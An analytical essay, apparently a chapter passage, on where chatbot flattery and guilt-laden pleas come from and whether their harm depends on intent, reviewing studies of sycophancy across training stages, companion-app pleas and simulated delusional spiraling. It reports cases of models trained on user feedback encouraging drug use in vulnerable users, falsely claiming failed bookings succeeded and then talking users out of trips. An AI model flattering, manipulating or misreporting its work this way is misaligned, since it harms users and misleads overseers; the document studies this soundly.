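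Each round of training multiplies the odds of a plea by four, because users are four times as likely to stay after a plea and the company trains only on conversations in which they stayed. If it had trained on all the logs, the rate would have remained at 10%. Nobody has defined a reward, and each version has only copied text. Anyone tracing the origin of a behaviour therefore has to ask how the developers chose the training text as well as how they scored the model.

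Selection of this kind may happen without a deliberate filter. Users who dislike pleas may leave the service, and the logs will then come mostly from users who respond to pleas. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* raises a similar possibility for recommendation systems that officially optimise only short-term measures. Companies repeatedly retrain and adjust these systems, which may push the systems towards whatever manipulative strategies earn the most in the long run.

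### Why an incentive does not settle the question

A model can behave manipulatively without an incentive to do so. For example, it can learn guilt trips from novels without ever being rewarded for making a reader feel guilty. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* concludes that one has to examine the whole training setup, including the data, because the objective alone does not reveal behaviour learned this way.

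An incentive is not sufficient either, since a system may never act on it. A system with little power over people has little to gain from trying to manipulate them. The length of time over which training counts rewards also matters. A recommendation system cannot make someone addicted with a single post, so one that is rewarded after each post has less opportunity to learn how. A reward for the next ten minutes of conversation could teach an app to plead with a user, but not to make her lonelier over several months so that she comes back more often.

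Carroll, Chan and their colleagues nevertheless expect incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that AI systems learn in practice. Testing this prediction requires evidence from models at different stages of training. Most of the evidence so far concerns sycophancy.

### The first comparisons of base and chat models

The early results conflicted, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. In 2022, Perez and colleagues tested models with questions in which a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions is right. A model that ignored the user's beliefs would agree about half the time. Large base models already agreed much more often than that, and RLHF neither added to the tendency nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in large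 base versions of Google's PaLM. It grew with model size, and further training to follow instructions increased it.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the test on OpenAI's models in *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023) and got different results. The base models davinci and davinci-002 agreed with the user 53.7% and 53.5% of the time. After a reader pointed out that the wording just before the answer might matter, nostalgebraist changed it and got 56.7% and 52.6%. Two models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions agreed more than 90% of the time.

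Agreement in a base model need not be flattery. Text with a certain slant usually continues with the same slant, so a model given a conservative's account of himself may predict more conservative opinions without representing anyone as wanting to please him. This would explain some agreement in base models, but not why the companies' models differed so much.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, labelled the features of answers in a large set of human preference data and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. People tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In one experiment that followed models through reinforcement learning, two forms of sycophancy increased. The models became more likely to judge a text kindly when the user liked it and to change an answer to fit the user's view. A third form,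 repeating the user's mistakes, showed no clear trend. This suggested that rewards can increase sycophancy, although the raters' preference for agreement did not strengthen every form of it.

### How ratings amplify what imitation supplies

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out how the two sources could combine. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from a standard idealisation of RLHF, in which training makes each answer more or less probable according to its reward:

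new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

Here r is the reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a user states something false, and every answer agreeing with it gets one reward while every answer correcting it gets another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β × difference in reward). If the model agreed one time in five before training and the exponent is 1, the odds rise from 1:4 to about 2.7:4, so it now agrees about 40% of the time. If it never agreed before, it never agrees afterwards, because odds of zero stay zero when multiplied.

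In this idealised picture, a model learns to flatter by imitation, and ratings make the flattery more or less common. The choice between imitation and reward is then partly a false one, because a model's flattery may need both. Real training does not follow the formula exactly, and as a model's parameters gradually change, it can start to write things it practically never wrote before.

Shapira and colleagues also checked whether reward models favour agreement. For each prompt containing a user's mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then had a model write several candidate answers and kept the one with the highest score, as Irvine and colleagues did on the Chai platform. Choosing among more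 candidates made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

The human preferences behind such rewards are mixed too. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of preference data, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating than the rejected ones on average, but the gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Raters therefore seem to reward unjustified agreement in particular situations, so we cannot assume that a chat model flatters because raters like flattery in general.

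### What each stage of training adds

Some developers now publish the base model, the finished chat model and the versions in between. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to predict the answers in curated conversations. As with next-word prediction, the training signal doesn't depend on how a reader responds to the model's output, so whatever this stage adds is imitation. Preference training follows, using pairs of better and worse answers. Some developers do this without a separate reward model, by directly making the preferred answer more probable.

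Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests of sycophancy on every stage of three small open models. The test closest to flattery looks at open-ended advice. It measures how often an answer validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance or accepts a doubtful premise. The percentages of sycophantic answers were:

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
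|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced most of the increase. Across all three tests, preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for examples that activated the model's internal pattern for sycophancy. In all three models, the four datasets that activated it most strongly came from supervised fine-tuning. The models also saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training.

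The result suggests that these models' own preference training was not the main source of their sycophancy, but the sycophancy may still have originated in ratings. Yang and colleagues point out that larger chat models, which had been through preference training themselves, wrote a sizeable portion of the curated conversations. If a large model learned from ratings to flatter and a small model then copied its answers, supervised fine-tuning would look like the cause.

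In their results, OLMo 3's largest increase on the test of agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning. That stage rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to reasoning problems. A behaviour can therefore become more common during a stage that uses rewards even if pleasing people doesn't earn the reward.

Yao and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sycophancy that earlier studies had often mixed. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families, with a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B". They measured how large a lead the model's own answer had before the suggestion, and how much the suggestion reduced it. The answer changes only if the reduction is at least as large as the lead. Post-training made the leads much larger, so chat models changed their answers less often than base models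 even when the suggestion moved them just as much. Someone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that post-training had made the models less responsive to users.

Every base model already gave more weight to some speakers than to others, such as a professor over a stranger who is usually wrong. In 200 comparisons between pairs of suggestions, base models and their final post-trained versions agreed 196 times on which was stronger. But when a user replied to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models that could do this task mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version gave them up more often than its base. In the Tülu family, abandoning correct answers was most common after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it increased at each stage.

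The largest of these comparisons covers 741 versions of models from 30 lines of development. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave each model a short moral story, such as one in which someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict for it, so that every version started from the same answer. The user then either disagreed or wrote something neutral. The neutral message was a control, because a model may change its verdict without any pressure. OLMo 3 did so 46% of the time at one point in its early training.

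In most model families, the models already gave way to users before post-training. OLMo 3's developers added data containing instructions and answers to the later part of the base model's training, so the base model had already learned from something much like curated conversations. When they added this data, the extra rate of giving way rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 training steps. In the Swiss model Apertus, the rate stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, when it rose from 0.10 to 0.27.

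Huang and Cai's result seems to contradict Yao and colleagues' finding that base models mostly keep their answers, but the tests differ. In Huang and Cai's main measure, the user states the opposite opinion, while in Yao and colleagues' test the user's challenge only expresses doubt. When the user in Yao and colleagues' test did name another answer, the base version of Llama 3.1 switched to it about half the time.

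Post-training mostly determines which stories a model gives way on. Hermes 3 and Meta's chat model come from the same Llama base, but on the peanut story, the user's disagreement raised the chance of a reversed verdict from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes 3 and from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's model. Two models can therefore have similar average scores but fail with different users or on different questions.

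All of these researchers measured agreement and validation, so their results are relevant to the first sentence of the invented message, "You're the only one who really gets me". The results are much less relevant to the plea that follows, which goes against what the user wants.

### Training on users' reactions

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests the effect of rewards from users more directly. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained the chat model on the best and worst conversations, had it hold new ones with the simulated users, and trained it again.

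The researchers created several situations in which a bad reply could earn approval. In one, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a strong temptation, such as returning to drug use, and likes being encouraged. In another, the chatbot fails to book a ticket, but the user cannot see the error. The original model behaved well in almost all the situations. Within a few rounds of training, it began to encourage drug use and violence, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

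Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapist's users "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Background descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It also treated two users differently when they differed only in these traits. The effect did not depend on descriptions that called the users gullible.

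This is good evidence that rewards can produce targeted manipulation, because the starting model rarely behaved this way. But the researchers decided how the simulated users would react, so the experiment does not show how many real people would reward such replies. It does suggest that a company should not be reassured if only a few would.

Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the problem, since the models trained on feedback often scored no worse than the original. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores did not differ. Mixing safety training into each round improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it supplied up to 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some situations. In the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users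 out of making the trip.

In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it had made the model too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term signals of what users prefer. This is the best-known case of a developer tracing flattery to the rewards it used in training, although outsiders could not repeat the comparison behind this finding.

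### Comparing the same prompts before and after

To find out where a model's pleas come from, one can run the same prompts through it at each stage:

1. Collect the versions of the model from before and after every stage of training, including any retraining on users' conversations.
2. Write several hundred openings that end with a user saying goodbye. Vary the user, so that some seem lonely or dependent and others do not. Add openings in which nobody is leaving.
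3. Give every version the same openings, once as a plain transcript and once in the format that the chat model normally receives.
4. Let each version reply several times. Have people who do not know which version wrote a reply mark whether it flatters or pleads.
5. Compare the rates for each kind of user as well as the averages.
6. If possible, repeat a stage with only its reward changed, for example by training on the same conversations without session length.

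The last step is the most informative because a stage of training changes many things at once, such as format, tone and how firmly the model holds its answers. Only a comparison in which the reward alone differs can show that the reward was responsible.

If one version pleads in 12% of 400 replies and the next in 15%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 percentage points, so the 3-point gap could easily be chance, whereas a rise from 15% to 40% is too large to be chance. Results for lonely users will be less certain because there will be fewer of them, so the test needs many more replies to them than their share of real users would suggest.

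| Where pleas first become common | Likely source | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| In the base model | Imitation of its training text | Chatbot transcripts or curated conversations in that text |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Imitation of curated conversations | A chat model trained on ratings may have written them |
| After training on ratings | Ratings that favoured warm or clinging replies | The same stage may have made the assistant more emotional in general |
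| After training on session length | Users staying after a plea | Users may have stayed because the replies were more entertaining |

A base model may treat the opening of a conversation as a story and write both sides, so a poor prompt format could make it seem more or less prone to flattery than it is. Yang and colleagues found that base models gave more malformed answers than later versions, and they recalculated the advice scores using only the coherent answers. Yao and colleagues ran their models with and without the chat format, and found that the format neither created nor removed the behaviour.

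The model in case 2 has had only the first stage of training, so its pleas come from imitating text. In case 3, comparing the model before and after training on ratings can separate the sources of the message's two sentences. If flattery rises after that training and pleading does not, ratings help explain the flattery, while the plea is left over from imitation. In case 4, one would check whether pleading rises after training on session length, and whether it rises more with users who give in to guilt. The person in case 1 has no earlier versions to test. One could ask whether he has used the line before and whether it worked, but his intention can be judged without knowing where he learned it.

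Outsiders can rarely carry out this test on a commercial app, because companies do not usually publish the intermediate versions. De Freitas and colleagues, for instance, could only record the replies of finished apps. If a company has built its app on a public model, a researcher can at least compare the app with that model. The difference will show the combined effect of the company's training and instructions, but not which of its choices was responsible.

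### When the base model has read chatbots

The hardest problem is that a recent base model may flatter because its training text includes answers from chat models that learned to flatter from ratings. People have posted a great many chatbot conversations online since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and developers gather training text from the web. The before-and-after test would correctly attribute such a model's flattery to imitation, but it would not detect the role of reward in producing the flattery it imitated.

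Transcripts cannot be the whole explanation, because the base models that Perez and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found to be sycophantic learned from text collected before ChatGPT existed. Apertus's developers included instruction-style text in the base model's training, yet the model rarely gave way to users before supervised fine-tuning. But OLMo 3 gave way much more often as soon as its developers added such text. Whether a model learns to give way may depend on the kind and number of conversations and on when in training they appear.

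When a model's training text is public, researchers can search it for chatbot transcripts. They could also train two small models, one on text from before November 2022 and the other on the same text plus chatbot conversations, and compare how often each flatters. For pleading, the source of the conversations matters as much as the number. People probably share a chatbot's strangest replies more often than its ordinary ones, so clinging replies from companion apps may make up a larger share of the conversations posted online than of those in the apps.

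This affects the verdict on case 2. The base model still isn't trained on its own readers' reactions. But the text it learns from may be more closely connected to readers' reactions than old love letters are, because training on ratings or session length selects replies for their effect on users. If a recent base model copied its plea from a companion app that learned it this way, the plea satisfies the literal reading of the explanation condition much more clearly. It might also satisfy the stricter reading, which requires that the behaviour would become rarer if it stopped working. If each generation of chatbots supplies text for the next, pleas that no longer keep anyone talking should become less common in that text.

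## Checking whether the harm depends on intent

A reader who stays online for another hour because of a plea loses the same hour whether the plea came from imitation, from training on session length or from a person who wanted company. This might suggest that intent matters only for blame. Checking this requires separating harm from wrong. Someone is harmed if she ends up worse off, and wronged if somebody treats her in a way she can rightly object to, even if it leaves her no worse off.

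Harm and wrongdoing can occur separately. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle imagines a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that sharpens her thinking and opens up new careers. The student can still object to how the teacher got her to take it. If a bad dream frightens a woman into missing a flight she needed to catch, she is worse off, but nobody has wronged her. Noggle finds few if any philosophers who think harm is the only thing wrong with manipulation, since manipulating people for their own good would then be unobjectionable. He does think that harm makes manipulation worse when it occurs.

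### Complaints that need no culprit

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes process harm, which is damage to a person's reasoning itself, from outcome harm, which is damage from what she then believes or does. On this account, manipulation always does process harm, because it "actively tries to subvert" the target's ability to decide for herself. It does outcome harm only if it changes her beliefs or behaviour in a way that is against her interest.

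If process harm requires someone to try to subvert a person's reasoning, a base model's message causes none. But Akbulut and colleagues measure process harm by counting phrases such as appeals to guilt, regardless of what produced them, and by that measure the invented message is equally harmful in all four cases. The measure seems closer than the definition to what a reader would care about. If undeserved guilt distracts her from her reasons for going to bed, her reasoning has suffered, even if she goes to bed anyway and nobody was trying to make her feel guilty.

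Some explanations of why manipulation is wrong also apply when there is no manipulator. On Noggle's 2025 account, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, and a mistake can be just as bad when no manipulator caused it. Noggle acknowledges the worry that people often experience manipulation as a violation, and a mistake by itself is not one.

The objection that manipulation harms autonomy still partly applies when there is no intent. If autonomy includes being able to reach one's own goals, false information and pressure reduce it wherever they come from. The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that even deliberate manipulation undermines autonomy, since the target still makes her own choice. She adds that a rational person would not reject all manipulation, because romance often involves a good deal of it.

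Other complaints require more than a bad effect. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, which requires a relationship to exist. A base model has none with its user, but a company that sells an app as a friend arguably does. Mills and Renzo develop the complaint of having been used, which depends on someone having a purpose.

| The reader's complaint | Does it need intent? |
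|---|---|
| "I came to believe something false" | No |
| "I made a worse choice" | No |
| "I now depend on this program" | No |
| "It distorted my thinking" | No, unless distortion means an attempt to distort |
| "It broke the terms of our relationship" | Not always, but it needs someone whom the terms bind |
| "Somebody used me" | Yes |

### What one message does to its reader

A single message can affect a reader only through its words, her situation and what she believes about the source. If all four sources send her the invented message at the same moment, and she believes the same thing about each, it will affect her in the same way. An intention that she knows nothing about cannot reach her except through what the source does. Roughly,

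expected harm = sum over readers and moments of q × h,

where q is the chance that the source sends the message to that reader at that moment, and h is the harm it does if she receives it, given what she believes about the source. Intent can change h by changing what the reader believes, and it can change q by changing who gets which message and when. Most of the experiments so far concern h.

*Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested praise from a source that plainly had no opinion of the person. In the experiment, 41 people worked with a computer on a cooperative task. Some received sincere praise, some generic feedback, and some flattery that they knew had nothing to do with their work. Compared with the generic-feedback group, the flattered participants felt better, thought they had performed better, and liked the interaction and the computer more. They responded much like the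 people who received sincere praise.

This suggests that flattery can work on someone who knows it is empty. However, 41 people in three groups are too few to show that flattery and sincere praise work equally well, and the study relied on participants' own reports. A pleasant feeling is not in itself a harm, but it can lead to harm if, for example, someone who overrates her performance then takes on work she cannot do.

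People may respond to computers and to other people differently in some ways. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz use an experiment with structured text conversations to challenge the idea that interacting with a computer is similar to interacting with a person. People may enjoy praise whoever gives it, while their sense of obligation may depend more on who is speaking.

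### Flattery about real decisions

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery could affect how people treat one another. In two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read a reply that either approved of the behaviour or agreed with the forum. In another experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they felt they were and how willing they were to make amends.

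| Experiment | Participants | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, "AI" or "human" adviser | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, eight-turn chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The experiment with "AI" and "human" advisers comes closest to comparing the same text from different sources. An AI system wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that the reply came from another person. The stated source made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants trusted the supposed human more, rated the reply's quality higher, and were more willing to ask that adviser again, but trusting the AI less did not protect them from its flattery.

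The label told participants who had written the reply, but not what the writer wanted. Someone reading a stranger's verdict on a quarrel probably takes it for an honest opinion. Telling participants that the stranger hoped to win their favour might have weakened the flattery and so lowered h, since people discount compliments when they see a motive. The experiment cannot settle this because it did not vary what participants believed about the writer's motive.

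The research also had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took a neutral reply as implicit approval. They compared approval with disapproval, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from flattery making people worse and how much from criticism making them better. All the participants were in the United States, and the ratings measured intentions rather than behaviour. However, when participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones.

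Dependence is another harm that can occur without intent. Participants who received flattery were 13% more willing to return to the chatbot, but this measured their expectations after one session. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, Dana Calacci, who studies AI's social effects, says that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer someone uses a model. The psychologist Anat Perry worries that people who get too little friction from others will be less able to deal with other people, which also wouldn't require any intent from the chatbot.

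### Telling readers that the speaker is an AI

Disclosure is worth testing because it changes what readers believe about who wrote a message without changing the message itself. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author.

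Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Messages labeled as coming from a human expert persuaded people by 1.04 points more than messages labeled as coming from an AI (95% confidence interval −0.80 to 2.89). The AI label and no label differed by 0.11 points. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of about 3 points, so it could have missed smaller ones. Older participants did respond less to the AI label than to the human one.

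The wider evidence is more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports an experiment in which participants found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. In another study, people disliked effective vaccine messages more when they thought an AI had written them. In a third, disclosing the AI's role made the source seem less competent but did not affect how people rated the advice or whether they intended to use it.

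These results may partly conflict because the studies measured different things. People can rate a message as less persuasive and still change their minds after reading it. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ratings of a political message's quality need not match its effect on readers. Cheng and colleagues also found lower ratings but unchanged influence.

None of these experiments tested a plea, and disclosure might matter more for pleas than for arguments. An argument for paying student athletes is equally strong whoever makes it. But "I'll be alone again" gives the reader a reason to stay only if somebody will be alone. If she learns that a program wrote it, she has grounds to dismiss it, although she may not manage to.

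### Pleas from a companion app

After auditing companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues tested pleas in an experiment. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with a fixed line that depended on the participant's group. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

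| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average seconds before leaving | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| Says that it exists only for the user and needs them | 41.7 | 0.93 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Pretends to grab the user by the arm | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 97.8 | 3.60 |

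The needy reply, which is closest to the invented message, kept people about 26 seconds longer than the polite goodbye. Participants rated how guilty, angry, curious and amused they felt. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why any group stayed longer or wrote more. Anger helped explain the extra messages, and curiosity explained the effect of the hint.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the user had answered the manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the user repeated that they were leaving. After the needy reply, 54% answered politely and 21% objected. One wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". People may therefore have stayed out of politeness, even if they did not believe that Jessie would suffer.

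The opening reply did not depend on anything a participant had said, so it could have an effect without anyone choosing it for that person. But GPT-4 wrote the later messages, and in at least one conversation it kept pleading, so the experiment mixes the effect of the fixed reply with that of the messages that followed. The experiment also cannot show how guilt works in a long relationship. A follow-up with 1,160 people found no difference between chats of 5 and 15 minutes, but it tested only the hint, and 15 minutes is much shorter than months of daily conversation.

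Being kept for 26 seconds is hardly an outcome harm. It might become one if it happened every night to someone who slept badly, but the experiment did not follow anyone long enough to test that.

How wronged people felt did not match how much the replies affected their behaviour. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one farewell and one reply from a fictional app, then rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average rating was 70 out of 100 after the needy reply, 46 after a neutral one and 43 after the hint. The hint had held people longest in the earlier experiment, but it made them no more likely than the neutral reply to want to leave the app, even though they found it more manipulative. Participants knew nothing about how the company had trained the app, so they were judging the wording. Relying on users' complaints to find harmful replies would therefore mostly identify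 the clumsy ones and could miss replies like the hint.

### False confidence that nobody planned

Flattery can also do damage over many messages that no single message would do. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who always updates her beliefs correctly on the evidence she thinks she has. They wanted to understand cases in which people became certain of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. One organisation has documented almost 300 such cases.

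The simulated user wants to know, for instance, whether vaccines are safe, and at first gives each answer a 50% chance. In each round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence in it. The chatbot has two relevant reports to choose from and mentions one. When it is impartial, it picks a true report at random. When it is sycophantic, it picks whichever claim will most increase her belief in the opinion she has just stated, and it may make the claim up.

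Suppose that vaccines are safe. A true report then has a 3/5 chance of suggesting safety and a 2/5 chance of suggesting danger. If vaccines were dangerous, the chances would be the other way round. Someone who trusts the chatbot should therefore multiply the odds of danger by

(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5

every time it reports a danger, and divide them by 1.5 every time it reports safety. Once she has heard twelve more reports of danger than of safety, the odds of danger are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous.

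An impartial chatbot almost never brings her to that point, because most true reports suggest safety. A sycophantic chatbot responds to an early doubt with a report that confirms it, so she is more likely to voice the same doubt in the next round. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each rate of sycophancy. When only 10% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic, significantly more users became 99% sure of the falsehood than with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the users became that sure.

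Another simulation separated flattery from error by using a chatbot that made random claims instead of agreeable ones. This chatbot also misled users, but less often than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero. The difference comes from adapting to the user, because the random claims did not depend on what the user had said.

The chatbot does not aim to convince anyone that vaccines are dangerous, and would just as readily have confirmed that they are safe. But it chooses each reply for its effect on the user's confidence, so it is less aimless than a base model. The simulation therefore shows that a false belief can result without anyone aiming at that belief, but not that it would result if the chatbot had no aim at all.

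Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies. When they restricted the chatbot to true reports, it misled fewer users, but it could still choose truths that confirmed a mistake. Telling users that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and letting them estimate how often, also helped. But when the chatbot flattered them in 10% to 50% of replies, they were still misled more often than with an impartial one. At higher rates the flattery became easy to spot. With both remedies together, a chatbot that was sycophantic in 20% or more of its replies still misled more users than an impartial one did.

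The simulation shows that flattery could do this kind of damage to someone who reasons perfectly, but it cannot show how often this happens. Real people are not ideal reasoners, and they can ask a doctor or a friend.

### Manipulative phrases and what people then do

Akbulut and colleagues tested whether the frequency of process harms, such as guilt trips, reliably predicts outcome harm. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion or made a choice, such as how to divide an imaginary investment between two funds. They then either read cards that favoured one side or discussed the matter with the model.

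In both groups that talked to the model, its hidden goal was to move participants towards a particular answer. In one group, the researchers told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave no such instruction and told it not to deceive anyone. Participants then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by giving up part of their payment for the study.

In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked for such tactics, and 8.8% did when they had not. On most measures, however, the two groups of participants ended up with similar opinions and behaviour. The instruction to manipulate had an effect in some cases. In finance, for instance, it made participants more likely to strengthen an opinion they already held, and in health it made them more likely to change sides.

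Appeals to guilt and fear correlated with less success, while maligning other groups and making people doubt their surroundings correlated with more. This does not show that guilt failed to persuade people, because the model may have used it when a participant was already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues compared a model told to manipulate with a model told only to persuade, so their results cannot show what happens when nobody has a goal. For ethical reasons, they also avoided causing real harm. They therefore measured outcome harm by whether people moved towards the model's goal, which might have been a good choice. They did not study companionship, where guilt may work differently than in a discussion of investment funds.

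### What an aim could add

The argument that the harm depends on intent rests mainly on q, the chance that a particular reader gets a message at a particular moment. Someone who wants a result tends to keep trying, adjust to the person and choose people who are likely to give in. A source that produces the same words without an aim might do none of this.

Persistence can matter a lot. If each plea independently has a 20% chance of working, at least one of five will work 67% of the time. The person in case 1, who is determined to keep the listener, may send five, while the friend in the transcript in case 2 may accept a second goodbye. But real pleas are not independent, and the reaction to Jessie's pleas suggests that some people would become angry and leave for good.

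Evidence about adapting to the person is mixed. Chandra and colleagues isolate one kind of adaptation and find that it adds to the harm, but they study simulated people. Akbulut and colleagues report that one study found AI messages significantly more persuasive when they matched the reader's psychological profile, while a later one found only small effects. All of this evidence concerns persuasion in general, not pleas.

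Choosing victims could matter most. Noggle suggests that emotional or financial desperation may make people especially vulnerable to pressure. Suppose an app has 1,000 users who each say goodbye once, and 20 of them are so lonely that a plea to stay would seriously harm them. If the app pleads at random with one user in ten, it makes about 100 pleas, and about two reach the lonely users. If it pleads with only the 20 lonely users, it makes 20 pleas and all of them do harm. The second approach does about ten times as much harm with a fifth as many pleas, so someone who only counted pleas would wrongly think it was better.

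However, training can produce this kind of targeting without anyone wanting it. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated feedback learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% of users who would reward it. The researchers also gave their models a hidden scratchpad, which the models had not had during training, to reason in before answering. Some of what the models wrote there was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified the behaviour that training had rewarded, much as people find reasons for something they were going to do anyway.

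Persistence, adaptation and targeting are therefore signs of intent rather than proof of it. A thermostat persists too. One could still measure how much each adds to the effect of the words, with an experiment in which everyone says goodbye to the same kind of chatbot:

1. One group receives replies that the chatbot writes for them, with instructions to keep them talking.
2. Another group receives replies that the chatbot wrote for somebody in the first group, in the same order and number.
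3. In both groups, some people receive one reply and others up to five.
4. Before the chat, everyone answers questions about loneliness. A day later, they say how long they stayed, how they slept and whether they regret staying.

The first two groups receive the same words, so if the first stays longer or regrets it more, adaptation is responsible. The researchers can use the number of replies to measure what persistence adds, and the loneliness scores to find whom the pleas hurt most, which they need to know to estimate the harm of targeting. Replies written for somebody else may sound odd, and people may leave for that reason. The researchers could limit this by using only short replies that do not mention what the user has said.

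Even this experiment would measure what a system does, whether or not it has an aim. Intent may be most useful for predicting harm that has not happened yet. If a developer blocks pleas, a system with only a habit of pleading will stop, while one that wants the user to stay will try something else. The booking chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained also changed tactics when filtering stopped its lies. But it learned the new tactic through further training that favored tactics producing the result, so the chatbot need not have pursued that result in any one conversation.

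Harm also depends on how many people a source reaches. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. A model that flatters millions may harm each of them only slightly and still do more harm in total than a swindler who badly hurts a few people. Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

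### Harm and wrong in the four cases

The person in case 1 can do the most harm to any one listener, because he can go on for months and learn what works on her. If he is deceiving her, he also wrongs her, even on an evening when she was glad to stay. If he is lonely and truthfully says so, she may lose an hour's sleep but have little reason to complain.

In case 2, the user has asked for a friend's reply and knows that a program is writing it. The experiments with Jessie and with computer praise suggest that this knowledge will not protect her completely. If she comes to rely on the character, or stays up late to comfort it, she is harmed. She cannot say that the model used her, and her staying in the conversation served none of the developers' aims. Whether they should have foreseen the harm is a separate question.

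The evidence from Cheng and colleagues bears most directly on case 3, because users ask chat models for advice about their lives. It supports concern about the flattery more than the plea. Flattery that ratings have made more common can leave a user surer of herself and less ready to apologise, whether or not anyone at the company wanted that. Part of the harm may fall on the person she does not apologise to, who never used the chatbot.

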